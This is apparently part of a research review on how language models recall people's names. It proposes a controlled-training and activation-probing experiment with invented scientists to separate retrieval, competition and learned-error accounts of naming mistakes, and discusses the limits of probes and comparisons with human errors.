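Mistakes can also enter during post-training, when a model may learn from answers it generated itself. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) tracked 1,955 questions that models had answered with invented facts. In one training run, the overall score on these inventions rose from 65.2 before training to 74.7 at the sixth checkpoint. But the score for the last group of inventions had reached 78.9 by the third checkpoint, well before the model generated them, so learning from its own output can't explain the whole rise. Researchers who want to rule out learned errors still need to search the model's own answers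 used in training, as well as the original text.

The most reliable solution is to decide in advance what a model can learn. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen texts into training 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Texts inserted 0 times show how well the model can guess, and the others show how its knowledge grows with repetition. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) adds deliberate mistakes by training on biographies of 2,000 invented people, 1,000 of whom also have a second biography that contradicts the first. Each birthplace and university name begins with a different token, so the first token of an answer identifies which name the model chose.

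Testing a model on invented facts can also rule out the possibility that it inferred an answer instead of recalling it. In the biographies used in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), each person has a unique name and six attributes, and no attribute follows from another, so a model can't work out someone's birthplace from their employer. These studies mostly ask for facts about a named person, so a test of naming would have to give the facts and ask for the name.

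### An experiment that could separate the accounts

Xia and colleagues conclude that separating retrieval from constrained search would require reading the target from a model's activations before giving the cue. Step-by-step reasoning gives away no letters, and it raised production by 31 percentage points in English and 6 in Chinese compared with trying again. But it cannot separate the two either, because a model may use reasoning to work out a word as well as to recall it.

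A decisive experiment could combine such a readout with controlled training:

1. The researchers invent scientists' names in groups of three that begin with the same token, have the same number of tokens and look equally natural, such as Maren Holvik, Maren Tasker and Maren Corbin.
2. They decide at random which name is the target, which belongs to a colleague in the same field, and which never appears in training. The first two are then real names as far as the model is concerned, and the third is an invented one.
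3. They add varied texts about the target and the colleague to an open model's training, and repeat some of them more often than others. For some discoveries they include texts that credit the colleague by mistake.
4. They ask about each discovery in several ways and keep those for which the model has given the right name reliably. Then they change the wording or add distracting text until it makes mistakes.
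5. Before giving any cue, they test whether the activations at the point where the answer begins favour the target over the other two names.
6. They strengthen or weaken whatever signal they find, and record how the answers change.
7. Only then do they supply the first token and see how the model continues.

Because all three names begin with "Maren", the cue favours none of them. Suppose the model gives the target's name in 45% of cases, the colleague's in 20% and the untrained name in 2%. If it were only assembling plausible names, all three should be about equally common. If it were recalling any scientist called Maren from its training data, the target and the colleague should be equally common. The target's lead over the colleague would mean that the model had linked her to the discovery.

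The intervention tests whether the model uses that link. If competition causes the errors, strengthening the target's signal should replace the colleague's name with the target's more often than an equally large change towards the untrained name does. Strengthening the target's signal should have little effect on misspellings, which arise later. The signal should also predict which errors the cue corrects. If the cue worked just as well when the activations contained no sign of the target, then either the readout failed to detect the relevant information or the cue supplied it.

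Cárdenas Piepereit built part of this experiment with common objects, but compared successful and failed naming on only 15 to 34 matched pairs per model. Researchers would need about 160 wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 30%.

Step 4 is the hardest, because a model that has learned a name well may rarely get it wrong. Forgetting is another source of errors. In experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, the learned pattern faded once training no longer included the relevant text. Researchers could let the model forget the invented scientists' names in the same way and test it at intervals. They would know it had once learned each name, but would still have to find out how much it retained.

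### What a readout can miss

A probe that finds the right name may have learned the answer during its own training rather than found it in the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard check, called a control task, which gives words random labels. If a probe can learn these labels too, its success on the real labels may come from memorising individual words. The equivalent in the experiment above would be to pair each discovery with a random scientist and train the probe on those pairs.

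Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) confirms this for small models that process balanced brackets. Probes could detect how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information from the activations had almost no effect on what the models did.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe can find the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In one task with about 50 possible answers, a probe of the final layer did so in 73.9% of the trials that the model got wrong, or 37 times the chance rate. The paper interprets this as information that is present but not used.

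*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a model always gives "Cannon" a score of 5, and gives "Leavitt" a 4 when she is the right answer and a 2 when she isn't. The model always answers "Cannon". On every error, a probe of its activations could identify Leavitt as the right answer, but so could her output score. The information reached the output but didn't raise her score enough to change the answer.

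The fair comparison is between a probe of the activations and a similar probe of the scores. If Z is the right answer, R the final activations and S the scores of the candidates, then

information missing from the scores = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. The difference is never negative, because the model calculates S from R. In the example it is zero. A clear difference on the model's errors would be evidence that information was lost on the way to the output, though it would not prove that the loss caused them.

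An intervention is more informative than a probe, but a probe can help to choose where to intervene. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, intervening on features chosen for both their activity and their alignment with a probe reversed 17.6% of a model's true-or-false answers, nearly three times as many as when features were chosen for alignment alone. Interventions can also mislead. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* points out that patching identifies positions that affect an answer, but not whether they hold the relevant information or only pass on an intermediate signal. If changing some activations turned "Cannon" into "Leavitt", the new activations might contain Leavitt's name or just a clearer version of the question. The comparison with a colleague in the same field helps, because a clearer question should not favour Leavitt unless the model has linked her to the discovery.

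### Results that would defeat each account

| Account | Result that would defeat it for a group of errors |
|---|---|
| Form error | Before the name begins, the activations favour the target no more than a colleague whose name starts with the same token |
| Competition | The first token brings out the target no more often than the colleague, and weakening the winning name's signal never brings the target back |
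| Composition | The activations favour the target over the colleague, and strengthening that signal restores the right name |
| Learned error | A model trained without the mistaken texts makes the same errors just as often |

The learned-error account is the easiest to test, because researchers can train two models that are identical except that only one has the mistaken texts in its training data. Suppose that model names the wrong colleague for 12% of discoveries. If the model trained without those texts does so for 11%, the texts explain almost none of the errors. If it does so for only 2%, the texts explain most of them.

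Competition is harder to rule out, because researchers could miss the signal it predicts. A model could spread information about the target over several positions, so that changing one of them had no effect. A negative result would be convincing only if the same method worked on answers that the model got right.

Composition and competition may also overlap. A model might have learned that a Norwegian physicist called Maren made the discovery, but not have learned her surname. It would then favour Maren Holvik over most scientists but not over Maren Tasker. For such errors, measuring how much of the name the model has stored makes more sense than deciding whether the model has stored it.

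### People and models on the same names

If the experiment showed that models select a person first and spell the name afterwards, it would establish two steps in the model, but not that they work as they do in people. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares how people and models choose between consumer products, states that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, but that different behaviour does imply different mechanisms. The second claim is too strong for names, because a person who has never heard of Cannon can't confuse her with Leavitt as a model might, even if both retrieve names in the same way.

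People and models can also make similar types of error but find different problems difficult. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared them on 400 puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. The most common type of error was the same for both, but the correlation between people's and models' success rates on individual puzzles was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. The picture-naming studies with damaged models likewise found that error totals could match even when the errors on particular items differed.

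Such parallels can still be useful. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to critics who think models and brains are too different to compare. It argues that different systems can converge on similar representations, and that these representations provide good hypotheses about the brain. One hypothesis about names might be that people and models are both more likely to confuse colleagues when the first name does little to narrow down the surname.

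Testing the comparison requires giving people and models the same names. Xia and colleagues had no human participants, and call a human test with the same materials "the decisive missing control". Such a test could use invented scientists, because neither people nor models would have heard of them before. Researchers could teach both groups the same discoveries, vary the number of repetitions and compare the errors name by name. They could also include pairs of names that start with the same sound but different tokens, and pairs that start with the same token but sound different. If people mainly confused names that share a first sound and models mainly confused names that share a first token, both might make more mixed errors than expected by chance, but for different reasons.
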